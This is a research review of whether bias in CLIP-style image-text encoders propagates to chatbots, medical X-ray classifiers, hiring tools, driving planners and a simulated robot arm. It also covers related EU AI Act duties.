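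None of the 28 correlations was statistically significant. Most were weak, and the strongest was 0.61 ($p$ = 0.06). When a CLIP model performed better on images of lighter-skinned people, the system built on it did not reliably answer questions about those people better.

With only ten models, however, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to count as significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate one. It could also have missed bias that all ten models share. Suppose that bias passes on completely, so that the bias $t_k$ of system $k$ equals the bias $u_k$ of its CLIP model plus some measurement noise $\varepsilon_k$. With invented figures, let the CLIP models average 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.02, and let the noise have a standard deviation of 0.05. The expected correlation is

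$$\frac{\operatorname{sd}(u)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{sd}(u)^2+\operatorname{sd}(\varepsilon)^2}}=\frac{0.02}{\sqrt{0.02^2+0.05^2}}\approx0.37$$

Every system in this example inherits the full bias of its encoder, but a study of ten models would probably find no significant link between the two. Ramos and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing models whose bias varied, but a correlation across models cannot show the bias they all share.

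### Do the models become alike?

The researchers explain the missing correlation by saying that, after enough training, the ten systems represent images similarly, whichever CLIP model they started from. Phi-3 is frozen and accepts only certain kinds of input, so the connecting network has to translate every encoder's vectors into much the same form. The remaining differences in bias would then be mostly random variation.

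To test this, the team computed the cosine similarity between every pair of images in a dataset for each model, then compared the models' lists of similarities. The similarity between two models' lists rose for every pair of models, from an average of 0.940 for the original encoders to 0.994 after the connecting network.

This is good evidence that the overall arrangement of images converges, but weaker evidence about bias, which may depend on small differences. Two lists scaled to length one with a similarity of 0.994 are $\sqrt{2-2\times0.994}\approx0.11$ apart, or about 11% of their length. If image similarities are typically around 0.5, that is a difference of about 0.055 per pair, more than three times the 0.016 gap that changed a label from "doctor" to "nurse" in an earlier example.

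Convergence also doesn't imply fairness, since ten systems can converge on the same stereotype. The results from Ramos and colleagues support the claim that differences in bias between these encoders had little detectable effect. This is narrower than their conclusion that the original model's bias becomes largely irrelevant to the bias of the finished system.

Other research suggests that freezing layers can instead help bias persist. Salman and colleagues planted biases in image models, as an attacker might plant a hidden trigger, and found that they could remain even when the data for the new task did not contain them. Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, suggest that this happened because Salman's team kept some layers frozen. Deliberately planted biases may be unusually strong, but the result shows that freezing an encoder does not by itself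 protect against bias.

### A model's rank changes with the pictures

A correlation between models requires a stable ranking of them by bias, and the same study casts doubt on whether CLIP models have one. The study used PHASE, a set of 4,614 web photographs of people with labels for gender, skin tone, ethnicity and age. The team sorted these images into clusters that all 29 models roughly agreed on, which gave five subsets: watermarked pictures, sport, music, walking and guitars.

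The model with the fourth-lowest gender bias on the full dataset had the highest gender bias on pictures with guitars. Model rankings by gender bias on the full dataset correlated at 0.59 with rankings on watermarked pictures, but at −0.01 with rankings on sport pictures and −0.12 with rankings on guitar pictures. The results for skin tone were similar, and only the watermarked pictures gave a significant correlation.

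Some of this reshuffling may be noise, since a subset could contain as few as 100 images. If half of them showed women and the model found the right caption 80% of the time, its accuracy on images of women would have a standard error of nearly six percentage points. But if even part of the effect is real, it offers another explanation for the lack of transfer. A CLIP model's bias on one set of photographs may not predict its bias on another, and is even less likely to predict the bias of a system built on the model and tested on different photographs.

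### Fine-tuning the whole model

Fine-tuning can overwrite an encoder's associations, because it changes the weights that contain them. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* by altering RoBERTa, a pretrained text model, and observing the effect after fine-tuning. The tasks were identifying people's occupations from online biographies with the pronouns removed and detecting toxic comments on Wikipedia.

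Bias before fine-tuning correlated with bias after it, at 0.43 for occupations and 0.59 for toxicity. Most of this correlation seems to arise because the same stereotypes occur in the pretraining and fine-tuning text. In a regression that included bias in both the pretrained model and the fine-tuning data, a 10% rise in women's share of an occupation's biographies went with a 6.5% rise in the ratio of women's to men's accuracy. A large change in the pretrained model's bias went with a change of about 0.5% in that ratio, in the opposite direction to the one expected.

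The experiments support the regression result. After the team reduced the bias in RoBERTa's embeddings, the fine-tuned model was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon if the surgeon was male. When they skipped pretraining and started from random weights, the pattern of bias across occupations correlated at 0.93 with the original pattern, so the biographies alone were enough to produce it.

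The pretrained model can contribute bias too. The researchers also deleted all mentions of identity terms such as "gay" from the toxicity data. The pretrained model kept its earlier pattern of bias, with a correlation of 0.93 between the patterns before and after the deletion, compared with 0.09 for the model that started from random weights. Evidently, the pretrained model and the toxicity data can each produce the bias without the other, so removing one source makes little difference while the other remains.

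In image models, the amount of fine-tuning data also matters. Wang and Russakovsky trained a network to classify gender so that its features would be strongly gendered, then fine-tuned every layer to detect 11 attributes in CelebA photographs, using 1,024 images for each attribute. They compared it with networks first trained on less gendered tasks, such as detecting hats, and measured bias as the difference between women and men in the rate of false detections.

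The gendered network gave more biased results for four of the 11 attributes: earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes. This extra bias was more likely when the attribute was closely correlated with gender in the fine-tuning data or was harder to learn than gender. It disappeared once there were enough labelled images for fine-tuning, about 512 for earrings and about 4,096 for bags under the eyes.

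Fairness gained before fine-tuning can shrink in the same way. *AdFair-CLIP* (2025) reports that on chest X-rays, FairCLIP, an earlier model trained for fairness, improved on ordinary CLIP's racial fairness by 33.84% in zero-shot use but by only 14.14% after transfer to another task.

### An extra round of gender-neutral captions

The closest experiment on image-text models changed the captions. In *Evaluating Bias and Fairness in Gender-Neutral Pretrained Vision-and-Language Models*, Cabello, Bugliarello and colleagues (2023) used LXMERT, ALBEF and BLIP, three older families of models that, unlike CLIP, can combine an image and a text inside the network. They trained each model for one more pass through a set of captions, replacing captions like "A woman walking her dog" with "A person walking their dog". They raised the share of neutral captions gradually, from 15% to 100%, because they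 thought a sudden switch might make the models forget what they had learned.

The researchers measured bias before fine-tuning by hiding the gendered words in captions and having the models fill them in. They then fine-tuned the models to answer questions, judge statements about pairs of pictures, and match pictures with captions. They concluded that bias amplification after fine-tuning is independent of amplification before it. Gender-neutral captions had no consistent effect on amplification in the fine-tuned models. On one set of questions, for example, amplification fell for ALBEF and rose for BLIP.

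Two features of the experiment weaken this conclusion. The measure used before fine-tuning was of how objects influence the predicted gender, while the one used for question answering was of how gender influences the predicted answer. The work on captions discussed earlier showed that bias in these two directions can differ within a single model. The neutral captions also did not clearly reduce bias on the first measure. One LXMERT model had an amplification of −0.036 on COCO, so it was already less biased than its data, and the extra training moved this to −0.001, about the same as the data.

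Performance gaps improved more consistently. On the question-answering dataset VQAv2, the gap between the best- and worst-performing groups of questions (those about men, women or people of unstated gender) shrank by 4.5 percentage points for that LXMERT model. Gaps also shrank on VQAv2 and in retrieval for most of the other models. The loss in overall performance was usually small. The larger ALBEF's accuracy on VQAv2 fell from 74.4% to 74.1%, although another LXMERT model lost about four points in finding the right image for a caption. Most results come from a single training run, so some of the smaller changes may be chance.

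Caption wording can therefore affect a finished model even when the model's bias amplification shows no clear change. A developer who measured only bias amplification would have concluded that the neutral captions had no effect.

### What follows for each use

When a system searches, sorts or labels by directly comparing embeddings with cosine similarity, its output is likely to reflect the embedding's associations. The propagation study supports this, as do the crime-related labels CLIP gave to faces, but the study doesn't show how large the effect is on any particular decision. Evidence that bias fades in fine-tuned models doesn't apply here, because nothing in the system has been retrained.

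The evidence is least settled for systems that keep the encoder frozen and train a small part on top. For chatbots built like those of Ramos and colleagues, a published bias score is a poor basis for choosing between CLIP models of similar accuracy. The encoder may still cause harm, and their result may not extend to a classifier trained on a few hundred images, far less data than their connecting network had. A better test would alter one association in an encoder, leave the rest as unchanged as possible, train the same system on the original and altered encoders, and compare the errors.

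When a model is fully fine-tuned on thousands of suitable examples, the fine-tuning data probably matter more than the encoder's original bias, as Steed and colleagues and Wang and Russakovsky found. The encoder matters more when examples are few, or when a developer has removed a group from the data to try to remove the bias. The 131-model comparison of CLIP's training data measured bias only before fine-tuning, so it doesn't show which case applies.

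## What happens when these models inform decisions about people?

A biased similarity score affects someone only when a system acts on it. The model scores how closely a person's image or file matches a text. A program then checks the score against a threshold, or ranks everyone by score and keeps the highest. Based on the result, an employer sends an invitation or a hospital moves a patient up the queue. Depending on where the threshold is set, even a small difference in scores can lead to very different outcomes.

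### From a score to a selection

Suppose an employer scores applicants' photographs by their similarity to "a photo of a reliable worker". In this invented example, the scores average 0.250 for group A and 0.240 for group B, and both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 0.02. The association score $d$ is then about 0.5, a medium effect by the usual convention. Let $\mu_g$ be the average for group $g$, $\sigma$ the standard deviation and $\Phi(z)$ the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. The share of the group that passes a threshold $t$ is

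$$S_g(t)=1-\Phi\left(\frac{t-\mu_g}{\sigma}\right)$$

| Threshold | Group A selected | Group B selected | B's rate divided by A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.230 | 84.1% | 69.1% | 0.82 |
| 0.250 | 50.0% | 30.9% | 0.62 |
| 0.270 | 15.9% | 6.7% | 0.42 |
| 0.290 | 2.3% | 0.6% | 0.27 |

Every row uses the same embedding. At the strictest threshold, someone in group A is nearly four times as likely to be selected as someone in group B. But the difference in percentage points is smallest there, at 1.7, so an auditor who looked only at that number would think the strictest threshold was the fairest.

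A rule of thumb from US employment regulators treats a selection rate below 80% of another group's as a warning sign. These scores pass that test at a threshold of 0.230 and fail it at the other three, so whether an embedding meets the rule depends on how selective the employer is. The same applies to a ranked shortlist, where the threshold is the score of the last person to make the list. If more people apply for the same number of places, the threshold rises and the ratio of selection rates falls.

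The same arithmetic applies to errors in diagnosis. Suppose a model scores X-rays for signs of an illness and flags scores above 0.270. In group A, healthy patients average 0.250 and ill patients 0.290. In group B, both averages are 0.01 lower. The model detects 84.1% of the ill patients in group A but only 69.1% of those in group B. It also falsely flags 15.9% of healthy patients in group A and 6.7% in group B.

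Yet the model is equally good at telling ill patients from healthy ones within each group. In both groups, a randomly chosen ill patient scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one 92% of the time. This figure is called the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It doesn't depend on any threshold, so two groups can have the same AUROC even though the model misses twice as many ill patients in one of them.

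### Chest X-rays

Most evidence on decisions about people comes from laboratory tests, in which a model judges real or invented cases but nobody acts on its answers. All the medical studies here are tests of this kind, so they measure disparities in a model's output, not harm to patients.

In medicine, radiologists' reports take the place of captions. CheXzero, for example, started from CLIP's weights and learned from chest X-rays paired with their reports, without separate disease labels. To diagnose pneumonia, it compares an X-ray with "The patient has pneumonia" and "The patient has no pneumonia".

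Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, tested CheXzero on five datasets from the United States, Spain and Vietnam, totaling about 859,000 images. On 666 X-rays that three radiologists had also read, the model was about as accurate as the radiologists or better, with an AUROC between 0.917 and 0.938 for three findings. But the share of ill patients it missed varied more between demographic groups than the share the radiologists missed.

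The researchers then examined false all-clears in MIMIC, a dataset from a Boston hospital. CheXzero more often labelled ill patients as having no finding if they were women, Black or aged 18 to 40. The rate of false all-clears was higher still for Black women, and about 20 percentage points higher for women aged 18 to 40 than for women over 80. Groups with more false all-clears tended to have fewer false alarms, which is the pattern a shift in scores produces.

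Some of the figures may be unreliable. The largest gap between men and women in the Spanish data, 24.1 points, was for a finding that appeared in only 102 images. The published p-values are as low as $10^{-206}$, which is hard to reconcile with a sample of 666 images. They may come from treating repeated resamples of those images as independent data.

The study also doesn't clearly show that learning from reports made the model less fair. On MIMIC's test images, CheXzero had smaller gaps than a similarly accurate model trained on disease labels, but its gaps were generally larger on the other four datasets.

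Sun, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Analysis of CLIP-Based Foundation Models for X-Ray Image Classification*, compared CLIP with three medical models of the same kind. They built a set of 1,200 X-rays, with about 50 images for each combination of six diseases, two sexes and two age groups. After fine-tuning on part of this set, the most accurate model, a version of MedCLIP, had an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of 71.1% for men under 60 and 52.0% for women under 60. Another model, GLoRIA, scored about the same for all four groups of patients, from 47.1% to 50.9%.

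Choosing GLoRIA for its fairness would not have helped the younger women, since MedCLIP scored higher for them than GLoRIA did for any group. The test set was also small, with about 60 images per group. If F1 is treated as a simple proportion, the 19-point gap between younger men and younger women has a margin of error of about 17 points. Still, fine-tuning on the same balanced images made GLoRIA fairer and the other models less fair, so balanced data did not guarantee balanced results.

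### Unequal errors at a shared threshold

In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) tested whether racial gaps come from a model's ability to tell ill patients from healthy ones or from the use of one threshold for everyone. They trained a simple classifier for each of 13 findings on the image vectors from each of nine published image encoders, including CLIP and SigLIP 2. This produced 117 models, each with a single threshold.

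None of the 117 models had a statistically significant racial difference in AUROC at either of two US hospitals. But the false-alarm rate differed significantly by race in 107 models at one hospital and 54 at the other. The median gap between the groups with the highest and lowest rates was 12 false alarms per 100 X-rays at the first hospital and 6 at the second.

Patient groups with fewer false alarms often had more missed illnesses. Among patients under 40 at the Boston hospital, the median false-alarm rate was 13% for Hispanic or Latino patients and 28% for White patients. But the models detected only 50% of findings in the Hispanic or Latino patients, compared with 70% in the White patients. A hospital that audited only false alarms would conclude that the models worked better for Hispanic or Latino patients, even though they missed more findings in that group.

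The AUROC result doesn't prove that the models rank every group equally well. At the Boston hospital, the median racial difference in AUROC was 0.060, but a difference typically had to reach about 0.082 to be significant, even before correction for multiple tests. Pooling hospitals can also create a misleading gap. When the researchers combined patients from both hospitals, 40 of the 117 models had a significant racial difference in AUROC, perhaps because the hospitals treat different mixes of patients.

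### Does the gap come from the reports?

The same team came closest to testing this. They trained their own encoders on X-rays and reports from the Boston hospital, and edited the reports for some of them. One edit removed 14 words for sex and race, along with ages written in digits. The other added a sentence stating the patient's race, sex and age band. The team compared each encoder trained on edited reports with one trained on the originals, making 52 comparisons across findings, network sizes and edits. None showed a significant change in the racial gap in false alarms.

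An untrained encoder with random weights had a similar median gap of 9.3 points, compared with 9.2 for encoders trained on reports without demographic words and 10.2 for those trained on reports that named the patient's group. The gap therefore doesn't require biased reports. The patients, the images and the labels used to fit the classifier seem to be enough to produce it.

Some developers of medical models suspect that pairing images with text adds bias. *FairEnc* (2026), a method for detecting glaucoma, starts from the view that aligning eye images with clinical notes makes image-based tasks less fair. *AdFair-CLIP* draws a similar conclusion for X-rays because its bias-reducing training worked better on image and text vectors together than on image vectors alone. This shows that the text vectors helped remove bias, but not that they caused it. In the experiments by Lotfinia and colleagues,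 however, training on reports usually went with a smaller racial gap. Of 54 significant differences between report-trained encoders and encoders trained in other ways, 51 favoured the report-trained ones.

The experiment used classifiers fitted to image vectors, without the text encoder, so it can't rule out an effect of wording on zero-shot diagnosis, which uses text vectors to choose the answer. Bias could also enter through the labels, many of which come from reports. Software extracted the disease labels in MIMIC from radiologists' reports, and Lotfinia and colleagues counted a finding as absent if the report didn't mention it. If radiologists omitted a minor finding more often for one group, a model that detected it correctly would appear to raise more false alarms for that group. Deleting words such as "female" from the reports wouldn't reveal this bias.

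### Examples that change a diagnosis

A hospital can also adapt a multimodal language model by including solved cases in its prompt. In *BiasICL*, Xu, Janizek and colleagues (2025) tested how the choice of patients in those cases affects diagnoses by three 2024 models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models had to identify cancer in photographs of skin and detect a collapsed lung in chest X-rays.

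The researchers kept the number of examples fixed but made cancer more common among the examples of one skin tone than the other. The models reproduced this pattern in their predictions. Cancer was equally common in both groups of test images, but the share that a model labeled cancerous differed by as much as 30 percentage points between light and dark skin. For men's and women's X-rays, the largest difference was about 10 points. The effect may have been stronger for skin because the models could identify skin tone from a photograph much more accurately than sex from an X-ray.

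Balanced examples didn't always solve the problem. Without examples, GPT-4o's skin diagnoses showed almost no gap between light and dark skin. With examples that had the same cancer rate for both skin tones, it predicted cancer about 10 percentage points more often for dark skin than for light skin. The test set had only 104 skin images, so 10 points is about five images in one group. But examples also made GPT-4o more accurate for dark skin and less accurate for light skin, whichever skin tone the examples showed. This makes it hard to predict the effect of a set of examples from its demographic mix alone.

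The diagnostic accuracy of newer models can still vary with a patient's stated race and sex. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* describes a test of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 286 cases, each presented with eight combinations of race and sex. A basic prompt produced ten significant differences in accuracy between groups, while a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning produced none. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the prompts.

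### Hiring

Researchers sometimes infer a risk in hiring from embeddings alone. In *Surgeons Are Indian Males and Speech Therapists Are White Females*, Siddiqui, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) found that CLIP and OpenCLIP associate medical jobs with particular demographic groups. They warned of consequences for AI-assisted hiring but didn't test a hiring system.

For a closer test, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) generated about 60,900 résumés for five occupations in *PopResume*. They used US population statistics so that education, experience, names and addresses varied with gender and race as they do in reality. Four multimodal models then scored images of the résumés from 0 to 100, with and without a computer-generated portrait.

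The team wanted to separate the effect of gender itself from the effect of qualifications that differ between men and women. Let $Y$ be the score and $W$ the applicant's education, experience, name and address. The direct effect is

$$\text{NDE}=E[Y_{\text{man},\,W_{\text{woman}}}]-E[Y_{\text{woman}}]$$

The first term is the average score that applicants would get as men if they kept the education, experience, name and address they would have had as women. A positive value means the model favours men for reasons other than those four things.

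Adding a portrait noticeably increased the size of the direct effect in eight of 20 comparisons. The portraits could also differ in hairstyle or glasses, so part of the increase may reflect other aspects of appearance. The study measured scores, and a change in score matters only if it moves someone across an employer's cut-off.

The overall gap between men and women can hide such effects. In six of the study's 120 tests, which also covered race and text-only models, the direct effect and the effect through résumé details nearly cancelled out, so the overall gap was close to zero even though the model still treated applicants differently because of their group.

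The closest evidence on ranking people by embedding similarity comes from text-only systems. In *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, Wilson and Caliskan (2025) simulated résumé screening with language models that retrieve the best matches for a job. Some of the systems discriminated substantially by gender and race, and Black men were the most disadvantaged. The simulation shows that similarity ranking can disadvantage a group, but it doesn't show how much an image-text model would do so, because it used no images.

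### Do people correct a biased ranking?

Employers often say that a person makes the final decision. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested whether that helps. Their 528 participants screened applicants for 16 occupations, with or without recommendations from a simulated AI system. According to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), each set of five candidates had two White men, two men who were Asian, Black or Hispanic, and one unqualified man. Participants chose three to interview.

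Without recommendations, or with unbiased ones, participants selected White and other candidates at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one group, participants favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases. This happened whether or not the bias matched common stereotypes. In the moderate conditions, the researchers based the strength of the bias on real embedding models, which in one comparison favoured White over Black candidates for high-status jobs 83.5% of the time. Participants who first took a test of their unconscious associations were 13% more likely to choose candidates who went against the stereotype.

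*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) reports a more encouraging result from a working recruitment service. It analyses 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. Jobindex's recommendation system compares the text of a vacancy with the text of each CV and suggests 100 people. Recruiters can use the list, search the database themselves or do both. The table gives a woman's chance of appearing at each stage divided by a man's, so 1 means equal chances.

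| Stage | Women's chance divided by men's |
|---|---|
| Top of the AI list, for vacancies where recruiters used it | 0.710 |
| People contacted from that list | 0.791 |
| People contacted through a further search | 0.876 |
| Everyone contacted when recruiters used the list | 0.854 |
| Everyone contacted when recruiters skipped the list | 0.813 |

Recruiters corrected part of the skew in the recommendations, and corrected more of it through their own searches. Comparing vacancies where they used the list with those where they skipped it gives weaker evidence, because recruiters chose when to use it, often based on the industry and how hard the job was to fill. The ratios also include all women and men in the database, not just those qualified for each vacancy. Kaya works at Jobindex.

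Differences between the two settings could explain the results. Jobindex hides names, photographs and gender from its recruiters, while the participants in the experiment saw names and student groups that signalled race. The recruiters could also look beyond the list, whereas the participants had to choose from five people. Human review may work better when reviewers can find candidates the system ranked low. Neither study used an image-text model, and a photograph would make it harder to hide a candidate's race or gender.

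The Jobindex data are the only evidence here from a live system. They show that its recommendations underrepresented women relative to their share of the database, but they don't show who got the jobs, or that any particular woman lost one because of the system.

### What EU law requires

*BiasLab* (2026) notes that the European Union's AI Act classes systems used for recruitment and for filtering job candidates as high-risk. Article 10 requires providers of high-risk systems to examine training, validation and test data for biases that are likely to harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to unlawful discrimination. Providers must also take suitable measures to detect, prevent and reduce those biases.

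These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products. A hiring tool would normally fall under the earlier date, and diagnostic software that counts as a medical device under the later one.

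The amendment also makes it easier to test for bias. Researchers can't measure a racial gap without knowing patients' race, and only two of the chest X-ray datasets that Lotfinia and colleagues used record it. EU law restricts the use of such sensitive data, but a new Article 4a lets providers of high-risk systems use it where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists the conditions, including showing that synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough and deleting the data once the bias is corrected. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the amendment extends this permission to providers and deployers of all AI systems and models.

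A company that builds a hiring tool on someone else's encoder may have difficulty checking the training data. OpenAI has never released the captions that trained CLIP, for example, so a company using CLIP could examine its own fine-tuning data but not the text from which the encoder learned its associations. A data check could also miss gaps that remain when the training data is balanced. Lotfinia and colleagues trained encoders on equal numbers of X-rays from each racial category and still found a median racial gap of 9.6 points in false alarms. Finding that gap required testing the finished system at the threshold it would use.

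## What happens when these models guide cars, robots and city planning?

A car or robot often turns a model's output straight into movement, whereas a recruiter can question a hiring tool's ranking. The best evidence that an image-text embedding can bring stereotypes into physical actions comes from a simulated robot arm. For cars and city planning, researchers have measured separate steps between text and decision, but the link between those steps is still inferred.

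### How language enters a driving planner

A planner is the part of a self-driving system that chooses the car's path for the next few seconds. Many planners learn by imitating recorded human driving, which shows what the driver did but not why. Some developers add text during training to supply the missing reasons.

Pan, Yaman and colleagues (2024), in *VLP*, align the planner's internal vectors with sentences about the scene:

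1. The system combines images from six cameras into a map of vectors that represents the scene from above.
2. For each road user and lane, a program cuts out the matching region of the map and condenses it into one vector.
3. A template turns the dataset's labels for that object, such as its type, position and future path, into a sentence. A frozen language model converts the sentence into another vector.
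4. A contrastive loss like CLIP's matches each object's vector with its own sentence.
5. The same kind of loss aligns the vector that determines the car's own path with a sentence giving the driving command and the path the human driver took.

The developer discards the language model after training. On nuScenes, a dataset of 1,000 driving scenes from Boston and Singapore, the method reduced the average path error by 35.9% and the collision rate by 60.5% compared with the previous best system.

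These sentences are unlikely to contain stereotypes, because they come from a template whose fields don't include a pedestrian's race or gender. Bias could still come from the labels, if annotators missed some pedestrians more often than others, or from the frozen language model's vectors for particular words.

In *VLM-AD*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2024) use freer text. They give GPT-4o a front-camera image with the car's recorded future path drawn on it, and ask what the car is doing, what it will do next and why. CLIP's text encoder turns each answer into a vector. The planner learns to predict these vectors from the same internal vector that determines its path, which is a form of distillation. GPT-4o also chooses the car's action from fixed lists, and the planner learns to predict those choices.

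With both kinds of text, the average path error of UniAD, an existing planner, fell from 1.03 to 0.88 metres, and its collision rate fell from 0.31% to 0.19%. Of the three written answers, the explanation of the car's actions reduced the path error most. It was also the longest, at 36 words on average, and so the most likely to contain an unsupported remark about a pedestrian.

GPT-4o's annotations contain errors. Five people checked the annotations for 50 randomly chosen images and judged 90% of the action labels, such as "stop" or "go straight", to be correct. At that rate, about 2,800 of the 28,032 annotated images would have a wrong action label. In one image, GPT-4o mistook a red pedestrian light for the car's own signal and wrongly answered that the car should stop. The reviewers didn't compare how GPT-4o described pedestrians from different social groups.

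*DSDrive* (Liu, Liu and Ma, 2025) trains a small language model to write out its reasoning as well as plan a path. A much larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-max, first describes each training scene, picks out the key objects and the risks they pose, and proposes a driving plan. A program adds the recorded path as the final answer, and the small model trains on the whole sequence. If the larger model labeled some pedestrians a risk more often than others behaving the same way, the small model could learn to do the same.

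| System | Text used in training | Where bias could enter | Language model while driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLP | Templates filled in from labels | Missing labels, or the language model's word vectors | None |
| VLM-AD | GPT-4o's explanations and action labels | Which road users it mentions, and how | None |
| DSDrive | Qwen2.5-VL-max's reasoning | Which road users it calls a risk | A small one that writes its own reasoning |

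### When would biased text change the path?

All three systems take the target path from the driving data, not the text. The recorded driving can therefore limit how much a stereotype in the text affects the path a system chooses.

Suppose one number inside a planner determines both its speed past a pedestrian and its prediction of the text. Let $v_d$ be the speed in the recorded driving, $v_t$ the speed that the text suggests and $\lambda$ the weight of the text in the loss. If training minimises

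$$L=(v-v_d)^2+\lambda(v-v_t)^2$$

then the planner settles on

$$v=\frac{v_d+\lambda v_t}{1+\lambda}$$

In an invented example, the recorded cars pass everyone at 20 km/h, but the text describes one group as a hazard and gives 10 km/h as the speed for passing them. If $\lambda$ is 0.25, the planner passes that group at 18 km/h and everyone else at 20 km/h.

A real planner's internal vector has many entries, so it can store the text's suggestion in some of them and base the speed on others. Both parts of the loss can then reach their minimum with $v=20$, and the stereotype is in the vector but doesn't affect the path. Text probably has more influence in situations that are rare in the recorded driving, because there is less data to counteract it. Developers also most want language to help in those situations.

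### Driving models that ignore the image

Two studies show that driving models can rely on text shortcuts. Neither concerns social groups, but both affect how to interpret claims that language improves driving.

The first shortcut was in questions written by a model. For *Reducing Text Bias in Synthetically Generated MCQAs for VLMs in Autonomous Driving* (Kulgod, Ye and colleagues, 2026), researchers at the robotaxi company Zoox started with ten-second videos of traffic seen from above, each labeled with what one road user did. Gemini 2.5 turned each label into a question and a correct answer, then wrote three wrong answers. The researchers fine-tuned a small image-text model, Qwen2-VL-2B, on these multiple-choice questions.

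The trained model answered 93.8% of the questions correctly. When the researchers blanked out the video, it still answered 91.9% correctly on questions that didn't offer "not visible" as an option, where guessing would give 25%. Before fine-tuning, it had scored 23.4% on these questions without video. The correct answers evidently differed in wording from the wrong ones, and the model learned to recognise the difference during training, although a manual check of a sample had found no obvious giveaways.

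The researchers then used correct answers from other videos as the wrong options, so that all four options were written by the same process. Without video, accuracy on the same type of question fell to 27.9%. With video, overall accuracy fell to 75.7%, which suggests that wording had inflated the original score. It recovered to 92.1% when the researchers also trained the vision encoder and removed the answer options from some questions early in training. The experiment tested one small model on one question-answering task, and the model didn't drive.

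The second shortcut affects planning. In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) trained several versions of a planner on about 50,000 examples of real driving. The full version received camera images and a text giving the car's speed, past positions and route, and wrote out its reasoning before planning. Other versions lacked one or more of these. The table gives their scores for three-second paths, with higher scores being better. The open-loop score compares the planned path with the human driver's. The closed-loop score comes from a simulation in which the car follows its own plan but other road users don't react to it.

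| Version | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| Images, driving data and reasoning | 92.56 | 92.38 |
| Images and driving data, no reasoning | 92.58 | 92.60 |
| Driving data only | 92.92 | 92.54 |
| Images and reasoning, no driving data | 54.56 | 79.19 |

The planner without images or reasoning did slightly better than the full version on both scores. A car's speed and recent positions nearly determine where it will be in three seconds on most stretches of road, so a planner can score well without images. This doesn't mean that a car can drive safely without cameras. The planner without images can't detect a child stepping into the road, but such events are too rare to affect its average score much.

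The written reasoning also had little influence on the path. The full version's scores changed by about 0.2 points when the researchers replaced the driving decision in its reasoning with an incompatible one from another scene. In another test, they reversed the sideways direction of the car's past positions, so that a move from the left looked like one from the right. In every case they inspected, a version with extra training in reasoning wrote a correct explanation for the real scene and then planned a path in the opposite direction.

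For this type of planner, a stereotype in the written reasoning might therefore have almost no effect on the path, and an auditor can't establish that the path is fair by reading the reasoning. The finding may not apply to VLM-AD, where adding text did improve the planned paths, but it is a reason to test the path and the text separately.

### Has caption bias changed how a planner treats pedestrians?

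No published study appears to show that bias in captions or generated descriptions makes a driving planner treat some pedestrians differently from others. The main results for VLM-AD and for the planners in Song and colleagues' paper are averages over all road users, so they can't show such a difference.

Audits have found bias in a different component, the detector that finds people in an image. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Azeem, Hundt and colleagues, 2024) cites audits in which these detectors were more likely to miss children, women and darker-skinned people. Missing a pedestrian is dangerous regardless of what the planner has learned. But detectors usually learn from boxes that annotators draw around people, without captions, so these gaps are not evidence that biased text affects driving.

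Nor would it be enough to split the usual collision figures by group, because collisions in these tests are so rare. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the collision rates for two groups. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs about

$$n=\frac{7.84\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

test images per group. For rates of 0.2% and 0.3%, that is about 39,000 images showing pedestrians from each group, while the whole of nuScenes has about 40,000 annotated images. Images from the same scene are also similar to one another, so the real requirement would be higher. Researchers could learn more from a simulator by changing only a pedestrian's appearance and measuring the car's speed and distance as it passes.

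### A robot arm that chooses between faces

The clearest experiment on physical actions is in *Robots Enact Malignant Stereotypes* (Hundt, Agnew and colleagues, 2022), which tested a published system on a simulated robot arm. A frozen copy of CLIP processes the command, and a trained network combines CLIP's output with overhead images of the table to decide what to pick up and where to put it.

The researchers placed two blocks on the table, each covered with a portrait from the Chicago Face Database. The people pictured differed in race, gender or both. The robot then received a command such as "pack the doctor block in the brown box". It could take up to three actions and could put one block, both or neither in the box. The team tested 62 commands in 1.3 million trials.

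Across all commands, the robot put blocks with men's faces in the box in about 50% of trials and blocks with women's faces in about 40%. The largest gap between two groups was 11.7 percentage points, between Asian men and Black women. Of the 28 gaps between pairs of groups, only the 0.4-point gap between Asian and White men was not statistically significant.

An overall gap like this could have causes other than stereotypes. For example, the arm might grasp some images more readily because they contrast more with the table. The researchers therefore also examined whether a group's results changed with the wording of the command. For each command, they divided the group's rate by the rate for White men, then compared this ratio with the ratio for the neutral command "pack the person block in the brown box".

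By this measure, the robot chose Black men about 10% more often when the command said "criminal" than when it said "person". It chose Latino men about 10% more often for "janitor". It was less likely to choose women of every group for "doctor", and more likely to choose Black and Latina women for "homemaker". Because only the wording of the command differed, these shifts are better evidence of learned associations than the overall gap between men and women.

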